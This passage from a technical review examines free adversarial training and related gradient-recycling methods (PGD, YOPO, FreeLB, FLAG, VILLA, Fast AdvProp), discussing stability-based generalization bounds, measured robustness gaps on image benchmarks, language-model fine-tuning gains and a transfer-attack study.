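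Robust overfitting shows up only on new images, while accuracy on the training images looks fine. Catastrophic overfitting differs because a stronger attack can expose it on the training images themselves. Rice and colleagues also trained a network with FGSM, using a step short enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, and its robust accuracy on test images still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

Early stopping was the best simple remedy tested for overfitting. It involved setting aside 1,000 training images, measuring robust accuracy on them during training and keeping the best network. An 18-layer network chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Stronger data augmentation and penalties on large weights did no better on their own.

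### Stability when one image changes

Suppose someone trains a network twice with the same random choices, but replaces one of the n training images before the second run. Training is stable if the two networks behave almost identically. More precisely, let S and S′ be the two training sets, and let h be the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause on an image z. Training is uniformly stable with constant s if, for every such pair of training sets and every z,

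$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(\theta_S, z) - h(\theta_{S'}, z)\big] \le s$$

where θ with a subscript denotes the weights learned from that training set and the average is over the random choices in training.

The expected gap between test loss and training loss is then at most s. To see why, let z be the image in S but not in S′. The second network was not trained on z, so z serves as a test image for it, while z is a training image for the first. The two networks' losses on z differ by at most s on average. The same argument applies to every training image, and so to the average over all of them.

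Adversarial training makes stability harder to achieve. A small change in the weights can move the worst-case perturbation to a completely different place, which abruptly changes the weight gradient. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, derived this bound for losses that are convex in the weights:

$$\text{gap} \le L\left(2L_x\varepsilon + \frac{2L}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t$$

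Here L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, L_x limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the image, and τ_t is the learning rate at update t. The term with n shrinks as the training set grows, but the term with ε does not. Both terms grow with every update, which fits the finding that stopping early helps.

### The earlier result on min-max learning

*Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) compared two ways of solving min-max problems. One takes a gradient step for the minimiser and the maximiser at the same time. The other solves the maximisation completely before each minimiser step, as PGD training tries to do.

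Their clearest comparison assumes that the maximisation problem is strongly concave, so that it curves down from a single peak. Leaving out constant factors, both bounds on the gap after T updates have the form

$$\frac{T^{a/(a+1)}}{n}, \qquad a_{\text{simultaneous}} = (r+1)\beta c, \qquad a_{\text{full}} = \left(\frac{\kappa}{2}+1\right)\beta c$$

The constant β limits how fast the gradients change, c sets the learning rate, and κ is β divided by the minimum curvature of the maximisation problem. The maximiser's learning rate is r² times the minimiser's. The bound grows more slowly with T when a is smaller, so simultaneous updates have the better bound when r is below κ/2, which means the maximiser's learning rate can't be too large relative to the minimiser's. Free training doesn't clearly meet this condition, because one step can be as long as the whole perturbation budget.

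Simultaneous updates aren't always better. Farnia and Ozdaglar showed that for some simple problems without strong curvature, the generalization gap can grow exponentially with the number of updates, and they observed this in an experiment.

Their neural network experiments used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. With one maximisation step per minimisation step, the training and test losses stayed close. With 100 maximisation steps, a considerable gap appeared after 30,000 updates, but the maximiser's learning rate was also five times higher in those runs. Generative adversarial networks also differ from adversarial training in having one maximiser for the whole dataset rather than a separate maximisation for each image.

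### The bounds for free and PGD training

Cheng and colleagues extended the analysis to free training. They assumed that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that the loss and its gradients change at limited rates, and that the gradient with respect to the image has length at least 1/ψ. The learning rate must fall at least as fast as c/t, where t is the number of updates. The budget limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. Their version of free training starts each minibatch from fresh random noise instead of the perturbation carried over from the previous minibatch.

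Leaving out constant factors, the bounds after T weight updates are

$$\text{PGD: } \left(\frac{T}{n}\right)^{\frac{\lambda_P}{\lambda_P+1}} \qquad\qquad \text{Free-}m\text{: } \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{T}{m}\right)^{\frac{\lambda_F}{\lambda_F+1}}$$

$$\lambda_P = \beta c, \qquad \lambda_F = \beta c\left(1+\frac{\beta c}{m}+\alpha\varepsilon\psi\beta\right)^{m-1}$$

where α is the perturbation step as a multiple of ε. The main difference is how the bounds depend on n. If λ_P is 1 and T is fixed, using four times as many training images halves the PGD bound but divides the free bound by four.

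This difference comes from how the proofs treat the attack. Both compare two training runs whose weights have drifted slightly apart. The proof for PGD assumes a perfect attack, whose perturbation can change abruptly when the weights change slightly, so it allows the two perturbations of every image to be 2ε apart at every update. The resulting term in the bound does not shrink with more training images. In the proof for free training, both runs start from the same random perturbation and take a few steps whose direction depends smoothly on the weights, so the perturbations can differ only in proportion to the difference in weights.

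This argument does not depend on simultaneous updates. Cheng and colleagues proved a similar 1/n bound for fast single-step training, which holds the weights fixed during the attack. The same reasoning covers a PGD attack with K steps. With q = αεψβ, the two perturbations end up at most (1 + q)^K − 1 times as far apart as the weights. The bound for PGD-K then also falls as 1/n, with λ = βc(1 + q)^K. Setting K = 1 gives the published single-step result. The theory thus favours free training over a perfect attack, but not clearly over the PGD attacks that people use. The remaining difference is that T is divided by m, because free training visits fewer minibatches.

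### Problems with the assumptions

The networks in the experiments do not exactly meet the smoothness assumption. ResNets use an activation function whose slope jumps at zero, so their gradients can jump too. Xiao and colleagues cite results showing that very large networks are nearly smooth. This helps justify the assumption but does not prove that it holds for a ResNet-18.

The sign function causes a more direct problem. With the usual limit on each pixel value, a tiny change in the image gradient can flip a sign and send that entry of the perturbation a full step in the opposite direction, so perturbations no longer change smoothly with the weights. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, found that for PGD attacks with the sign function, their bound approaches a constant instead of zero as n grows. Free training uses the same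 function with longer steps.

Cheng and colleagues checked the assumption about the image gradient. In their free-training runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gradient's smallest length was around 0.001, so ψ is about 1,000. This is finite, as the theory requires, but it can make λ_F very large.

The learning rate stayed at 0.1 for the first half of training, about 39,000 updates, so c must be at least 3,900 to satisfy the assumption. Unless β is tiny, both exponents are then practically 1. With the constant factors put back, each bound is close to the number of passes over the data, which is 200 for PGD and 50 for Free-4. The theory assumes a loss of at most 1, so neither bound rules anything out. *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* (2022) recommends bounds that depend on the training algorithm because older kinds easily become meaningless in practice, but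 here the algorithm-dependent bounds are meaningless too.

Even a meaningful upper bound would not show which method has the smaller gap, because the true gap could be anywhere below it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also cite work, including Xing, Song and Cheng's *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, that gives a lower bound on the instability of PGD training. But that bound shows only that training is unstable on some problems, and unstable training can still generalise well. Xiao and colleagues' analysis even suggests the opposite about attack strength, giving a weaker attack a larger bound because it adds the attack's error to ε.

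### The measured gaps

Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every method made the same number of weight updates, so PGD and single-step training made 200 passes over the data, while Free-m made 200/m. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at the end of training, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The single-step method used a step of 7/255 because 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting.

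| Training | CIFAR-10, training images | CIFAR-10, test images | Gap | CIFAR-100, training images | CIFAR-100, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 96.0 | 20.3 | 75.7 |
| Single-step | 81.4 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 70.3 | 17.3 | 53.0 |
| Free-2 | 37.9 | 28.2 | 9.7 | 36.9 | 15.0 | 21.9 |
| Free-4 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 17.4 | 52.9 | 22.4 | 30.5 |
| Free-6 | 58.8 | 47.2 | 11.6 | 43.2 | 24.5 | 18.7 |
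| Free-8 | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 11.8 |
| Free-10 | 52.7 | 46.9 | 5.8 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 7.7 |

Free training has a much smaller gap in every case, and with m of 4 or more it is also more robust on test images. Free-8 beats PGD-10 by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 with a small fraction of the computation. The free-trained networks also resist black-box attacks better, including one based on random search, so misleading gradients are unlikely to explain their advantage.

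Most of the reduction in the gap nevertheless comes from a weaker fit to the training images. On CIFAR-10, Free-8's gap is 44 points smaller than PGD-10's because its accuracy is 39.5 points lower on training images and only 4.5 points higher on test images. A small gap also does not guarantee robustness on test images. Free-2's gap on CIFAR-10 is less than a fifth of PGD-10's, but Free-2 is the least robust network in the table on test images.

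The PGD networks in the table had also trained well past their best point. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD network, a similar 18-layer design, had 53.1% robust accuracy, about five points more than Free-8. Free training still has a practical advantage, since it needs no held-out images to decide when to stop.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods after 50 of the 200 epochs, counting replays for free training. The PGD network had 53.7% robust accuracy on training images and 47.1% on test images, a gap of 6.6 points. The free-trained network had 37.0% and 35.4%, a gap of 1.6 points, but it was almost 12 points less robust on test images. PGD training can therefore also have a small gap without simultaneous updates if it stops early.

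### Simultaneous updates or fewer passes

Free training makes fewer passes over the data, which gives the network fewer chances to memorise each image. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of simultaneous updates.

The Tiny ImageNet results suggest that overfitting depends heavily on the number of passes, m. At 4/255, the gap was 86.1 points for PGD-10, 85.3 for Free-4, 81.8 for Free-6, 44.5 for Free-8 and 22.7 for Free-10. All the free-trained networks used simultaneous updates, but those with m of 4 or 6 overfitted almost as badly as the PGD network. Robust accuracy on test images was low throughout, rising from 13.9% for PGD-10 to 16.8% for Free-10.

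Cheng and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, from 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. As the set grew, the generalization gap shrank faster under free training than under PGD, which is what their theory implies. But they kept the number of updates fixed, so training also made five times as many passes over the smallest set as over the largest.

The same researchers built a free version of TRADES, a method that trains on clean images and adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the network's output. The table compares Free-TRADES at m = 4 with TRADES over five runs. The L2 budget limits the perturbation's length to 128/255, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

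| Dataset and budget | TRADES, test | Free-TRADES, test | TRADES, gap | Free-TRADES, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 32.8 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 50.4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 64.0 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 25.3 | 25.4 | 57.3 | 21.1 |

The gap between training and test robustness shrinks in all four comparisons, but test robustness improves only with the L2 budget. With the per-pixel budget, Free-TRADES lowers robust accuracy by 24 to 37 points on the training images and barely raises it on the test images.

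Tian and Mao found that a smaller gap can accompany a weaker attack even without simultaneous updates. They replaced the sign function in PGD training with a smooth approximation. Smoother approximations reduced the gap but also weakened the attack, and training on the weaker attack could leave the network vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on the training images.

A fairer test of simultaneous updates would run PGD and free training for the same number of passes and compare their generalization gaps at equal robust accuracy on the training images. In Wong and colleagues' shorter runs, PGD-7 was more robust than Free-8, so a short schedule seems to help PGD training at least as much as it helps free training.

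## Variants that reuse gradients but update the weights differently

Free training updates the weights after every backward pass, before the attack on the minibatch is over. Several other methods reuse the same gradients but keep the weights fixed until the attack ends, then make one update from all the weight gradients collected. Their perturbation steps never rely on outdated weights, but they make fewer weight updates for the same amount of computation. SORA also makes one update per minibatch, but it uses the reused image gradient only to set the length of later attack steps.

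### Summing the weight gradients in YOPO

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, developed a method of this kind, YOPO, at about the same time as free training. It relies on the fact that the perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. If f₀ is the output of that layer and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to f₀, the image gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta L = \left(\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top} p$$

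Computing p takes a full forward and backward pass, but the other factor involves only the first layer. YOPO-m-n computes p, holds it constant for n perturbation steps that recompute only the first-layer factor, and repeats this m times. It then adds up the m weight gradients and applies the total in one update. YOPO-5-3 therefore takes 15 perturbation steps with about five full passes.

The n steps that use only the first layer may achieve less than n steps normally would. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, pointed out that the first layer in these experiments is linear, so ∂f₀/∂δ is constant and all n steps go in the same direction. Apart from clipping, they amount to one step n times as long. With the step size of 2/255 that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, YOPO-5-3 is then much like five steps of 6/255.

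Zhang and colleagues described Free-m as essentially YOPO-m-1 without the delay in the weight update. They preferred the delay because it lets momentum build up across different minibatches. They warned that building it up across several versions of one minibatch would cause serious overfitting. Cheng and colleagues later found that free training overfits much less than PGD training, so the warning seems too strong.

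The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a Wide ResNet-34, in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.03 | 0.00 | 233 |
| PGD-5 | 89.65 | 43.85 | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.30 | 47.04 | 2,713 |
| Free-8 | 86.29 | 47.00 | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27 | 43.04 | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70 | 47.98 | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was one point more robust than free training and took about 70% of the time. It also took less than a third as long as PGD-5, although Zhang and colleagues say that an epoch of either method requires about the same computation. YOPO-5-3 must therefore have saved most of that time by training for fewer epochs. Zhang and colleagues ran free training with its public code, so differences in implementation may partly explain why it took longer than YOPO-5-3.

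Shafahi and colleagues objected that YOPO's best result came from a wider network and larger minibatches than theirs, both of which increase robustness. They repeated free training with YOPO's type of network, a Wide ResNet 34-10, using minibatches of 256 images and m = 10. Robust accuracy against PGD-20 was 48.03%, compared with 47.98% for YOPO-5-3, so YOPO's delayed weight update brought no visible gain in robustness. The comparison does not show which method is faster.

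### Averaging the weight gradients in FreeLB

FreeLB, short for "Free Large-Batch", applies gradient recycling to language models. Zhu and colleagues used it for fine-tuning, which adapts a model already trained on large amounts of text to a particular task. They wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not resistance to attack. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images, but earlier work had found that it could raise accuracy on language tasks.

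Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by a small amount. FreeLB instead perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words inside the model. The budget ε limits the total length of the perturbation, not the change to each entry. If X stands for the embeddings of a text, FreeLB-K does the following for each minibatch:

```
1   δ = small random noise; g = 0
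2   repeat K times:
3       g = g + (1/K) · average over the minibatch of ∇θ L(θ, X + δ, y)
4       g_x = ∇δ L(θ, X + δ, y), from the same backward pass
5       δ = δ + α · g_x / ‖g_x‖, then shorten δ to length ε if it is longer
6   θ = θ − τ · g
```

FreeLB collects the weight gradients that PGD training would discard (line 3) and updates the weights with their average (line 6). The last perturbation update (line 5) has no effect, because FreeLB starts the next minibatch from fresh noise. With K = 3, the model therefore trains on the random start and on the perturbations after one and two steps.

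This procedure approximately minimises

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal{I}_t} L(\theta,\,X+\delta_t,\,y)\right], \qquad \mathcal{I}_t=\{\delta:\ \|\delta-\delta_0\|\le \alpha t,\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

The set 𝓘ₜ contains every perturbation within the budget that t steps of length α could reach from the random start δ₀. For t = 0 it contains only δ₀. PGD training minimises the loss at one approximate worst case, while FreeLB minimises the average loss over K perturbations of increasing strength. This has the same effect as training on a minibatch K times as large, hence the name.

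Zhu and colleagues departed from free training because it computes perturbations with gradients from before the latest weight update. They call this the stale gradient problem and expected it to be worse with larger steps. FreeLB avoids it by keeping the weights fixed throughout the attack.

In the earlier worked example with a two-input classifier, Free-3 moved the weights from (−0.02, 1) to (0.055, 1.019). Keeping the weights fixed for all three passes and then updating them with the sum of the gradients gives almost the same result, (0.060, 1.019). Updating them with the average, as in FreeLB, gives (0.007, 1.006). At the same learning rate, summing or averaging the gradients matters far more in this simple example than delaying the update. A fair comparison of update schemes therefore needs a separately tuned learning rate for each.

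### What FreeLB costs

The table compares the computation for one visit to a minibatch.

| Training | Gradient computations | Weight updates | Weight gradients used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | The only one |
| PGD-K | K + 1 | 1 | At the final perturbation |
| Free-m | m | m | Each one immediately |
| YOPO-m-n | about m | 1 | Sum of m |
| FreeLB-K | K | 1 | Average of K |

FreeLB-3 and Free-3 use the same amount of computation each time they visit a minibatch, but only Free-3 makes fewer passes over the data to compensate. FreeLB-3 therefore takes about three times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Its weight gradients are free in the sense that they come from backward passes the attack already needs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the overhead was still significant.

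### Does FreeLB improve accuracy?

On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall test score from 78.3 to 79.4. An ensemble of seven larger RoBERTa models per task, trained with FreeLB, scored 88.8, compared with 88.5 for RoBERTa without FreeLB. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's test accuracy from 64.44% to 65.36%.

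Zhu and colleagues also compared FreeLB with PGD and free training on RoBERTa, using the same step size and number of steps. FreeLB did best on all eight tasks, but sometimes by very little. Its median accuracy at recognising duplicate questions was 92.60%, against about 92.5% for both PGD and free training. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, FreeLB reached 88.13% and ordinary fine-tuning 85.61%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.7 points over five runs. One of the five free training runs on RTE failed to converge, and PGD had a similar failure on another task.

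Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can reintroduce staleness. If each pass switches off different parts, each perturbation step attacks a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by switching off the same parts in all K passes. This raised FreeLB's median accuracy on RTE from 87.14% to 88.13%, and it also helped on the other two tasks they tried.

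The FreeLB paper also measured how much a long PGD attack on the embeddings could raise the loss. The median increase was smallest for FreeLB on all three tasks tested. On RTE, for example, it was 0.00030, compared with 0.00047 for PGD training and 0.00051 for ordinary fine-tuning. But people attack language models by changing words rather than embeddings, and the tests included no such attacks. A smaller increase in loss also did not always come with higher accuracy. On one of the three tasks, the FreeLB model tested had 91.17% accuracy, while the ordinary fine-tuned model had 91.67%.

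It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the perturbations adversarially. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* mentions a continuing concern about whether the adversarial examples themselves help language models in this kind of training. FreeLB also averages the gradient over K noisy versions of each text, which might help even if the noise were random. Replacing the attack steps with random ones, while keeping K passes per update, would separate the two effects.

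### The same scheme for graphs and for images with text

*Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies the scheme to graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as products or molecules. Its method, FLAG, perturbs the numbers that describe each item and leaves the links unchanged. Like FreeLB, FLAG averages the weight gradients from several attack steps, usually three, and updates the weights once. It doesn't clip the perturbation to a budget, because such data has no accepted limit for an unnoticeable change.

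On a large product graph, FLAG raised the test accuracy of a standard network from 79.45% to 81.76%. Free training reached 79.42% and PGD training 80.96%. Kong and colleagues attributed free training's poor result to outdated perturbations. But they used eight attack steps for free training and PGD and only three for FLAG, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of when the weights are updated.

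They also shortened FLAG's schedule to 91 minutes, about the same as the 88 minutes for ordinary training, and accuracy was 80.64%, still 1.2 points above ordinary training. In this case, adversarial perturbations improved clean accuracy with almost no extra training time, which is what free training had aimed to do for robustness.

Kong and colleagues suspect that the data, not the network, explains why adversarial training helps on graphs and text but hurts on images. Graph features often take discrete values, such as whether a word appears in a description, while pixel brightness varies almost continuously. In a small experiment, FGSM training improved a graph network on the original discrete features but lowered its accuracy after they added enough random noise to make the features continuous. They had no theoretical explanation for this.

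*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended FreeLB to models that take both images and text. Its method, VILLA, perturbs either the word embeddings or the numerical features of image regions, but not both at once. It adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the model's predicted probabilities, even if the most likely answer stays the same. On a test where the model must answer a question about an image and pick the right justification, VILLA raised the accuracy of a large model from 62.8% to 65.7%.

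The gradient averaging and the added penalty both contribute to the accuracy gains. When Gan and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model to answer questions about images, FreeLB alone raised accuracy from 72.70% to 72.82%, and VILLA, which adds the penalty, raised it to 73.29%. On the justification test, FreeLB alone produced most of the gain.

The VILLA paper estimates that the method takes K times as much computation as ordinary training, typically with K = 3. To limit this, the researchers used it for only the last 75,000 of the 500,000 updates in the large model's initial training. At three times the usual computation per update, that adds about 30% to the total.

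### Gradient recycling and batch normalisation

Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Fast AdvProp* that recycling gradients can make training unstable. They were trying to speed up AdvProp, a method that trains image classifiers on both clean and adversarial images to improve accuracy on ordinary and distorted images. AdvProp uses separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images. With a five-step attack, it takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training.

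Fast AdvProp attacks only 20% of the images in each minibatch and takes a single step from random noise. The pass that computes this step also supplies a weight gradient for the noisy images. The method combines this gradient with those for the clean and adversarial images and updates the weights once.

In Mei and colleagues' first attempt, the loss became undefined during training. They conjectured that the cause was a mismatch in the means and variances used for batch normalisation. These normally come from the current minibatch during training, and from running averages over many minibatches during testing. Attacks usually run the network in testing mode, so the recycled gradient came from a network that normalised its signals differently from the one in the other training passes. To remedy this, they used the current minibatch's statistics for the attack too.

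This also raised training accuracy on adversarial images to 88.0%, compared with 73.3% on clean ones, although adversarial images should be harder. Batch normalisation mixes information from all the images in a group, and the attack and the training pass used the same group, so the shared statistics apparently revealed information about the correct labels. Mei and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the adversarial images between processors before training on them, so that each image was normalised with a different group. Validation accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%.

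Mei and colleagues needed two further corrections to beat ordinary training. Attacked images go through the network twice, once with noise and once with the finished perturbation, so the first correction halves the weight of each pass. The second rescales the gradients so that the separate normalisation layers learn at similar speeds, although far fewer images go through the adversarial ones. Together, the corrections raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.20%, the same as for ordinary training, to 76.53%.

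Attacking a fifth of the images adds 20% to the computation per epoch, so training was cut from 105 epochs to 87 to keep the total computation equal to that of ordinary training. The gain of 0.3 points is small, but accuracy also improved on distorted and stylised images. AdvProp with a one-step attack reached 77.5% accuracy, at three times the computation. These experiments tested robustness to distortions such as blur, not to deliberate attacks.

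### Free training as a tool for studying transferred attacks

Free training takes relatively little compute, so it is also useful for experiments that need many adversarially trained networks. In *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa used it to train 36 types of ImageNet network, with m = 4 and a budget of 2/255, to test whether adversarial training makes a network more useful to an attacker.

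A transfer attack uses adversarial images built on one network, the surrogate, against a target whose weights the attacker doesn't know. Awad and colleagues chose four small surrogate designs and eight larger target designs, each in an ordinary and a free-trained version. They attacked 2,000 images with a budget of 16/255, using a method designed to transfer well between different types of network. The table shows the targets' average accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

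| Surrogate | Free-trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Free-trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Attacks built on free-trained surrogates did better by 6 points against ordinary targets and by 35 points against free-trained ones. Awad and colleagues argue that adversarial training leads networks to rely on similar, meaningful features, such as an animal's head or legs, while ordinary networks rely more on textures specific to each network. An attack on the shared features would then transfer more easily. In a related observation from 2019, Shafahi and colleagues found that, with a large budget of 30/255, adversarial images for their free-trained CIFAR-10 network started to look like the wrong class that the network had assigned them.

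Free-trained targets unsurprisingly did badly, since the attack budget was eight times the training budget. A direct 20-step attack at only 5/255 cut one free-trained network, DenseNet-121, to 8.1% accuracy. Attacks from ordinary surrogates were much weaker against the same targets, so someone who tests a free-trained network only with these attacks could greatly overestimate its robustness.

The ordinary networks used published weights, so they may also differ from the free-trained ones in training schedule and data augmentation. The free-trained networks were not especially robust. The ResNet-50 had 31.5% accuracy against PGD-20 at 2/255, about 12 points below what the original Free-4 network achieved under a longer attack. Awad and colleagues used perturbation steps of 0.6/255 instead of the full 2/255, and for convolutional networks they used the loss on clean images to decide when to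 stop training. Either choice could have reduced robustness. They trained no networks with PGD, so the experiment does not show whether the stronger transfer is specific to free training or common to adversarial training.
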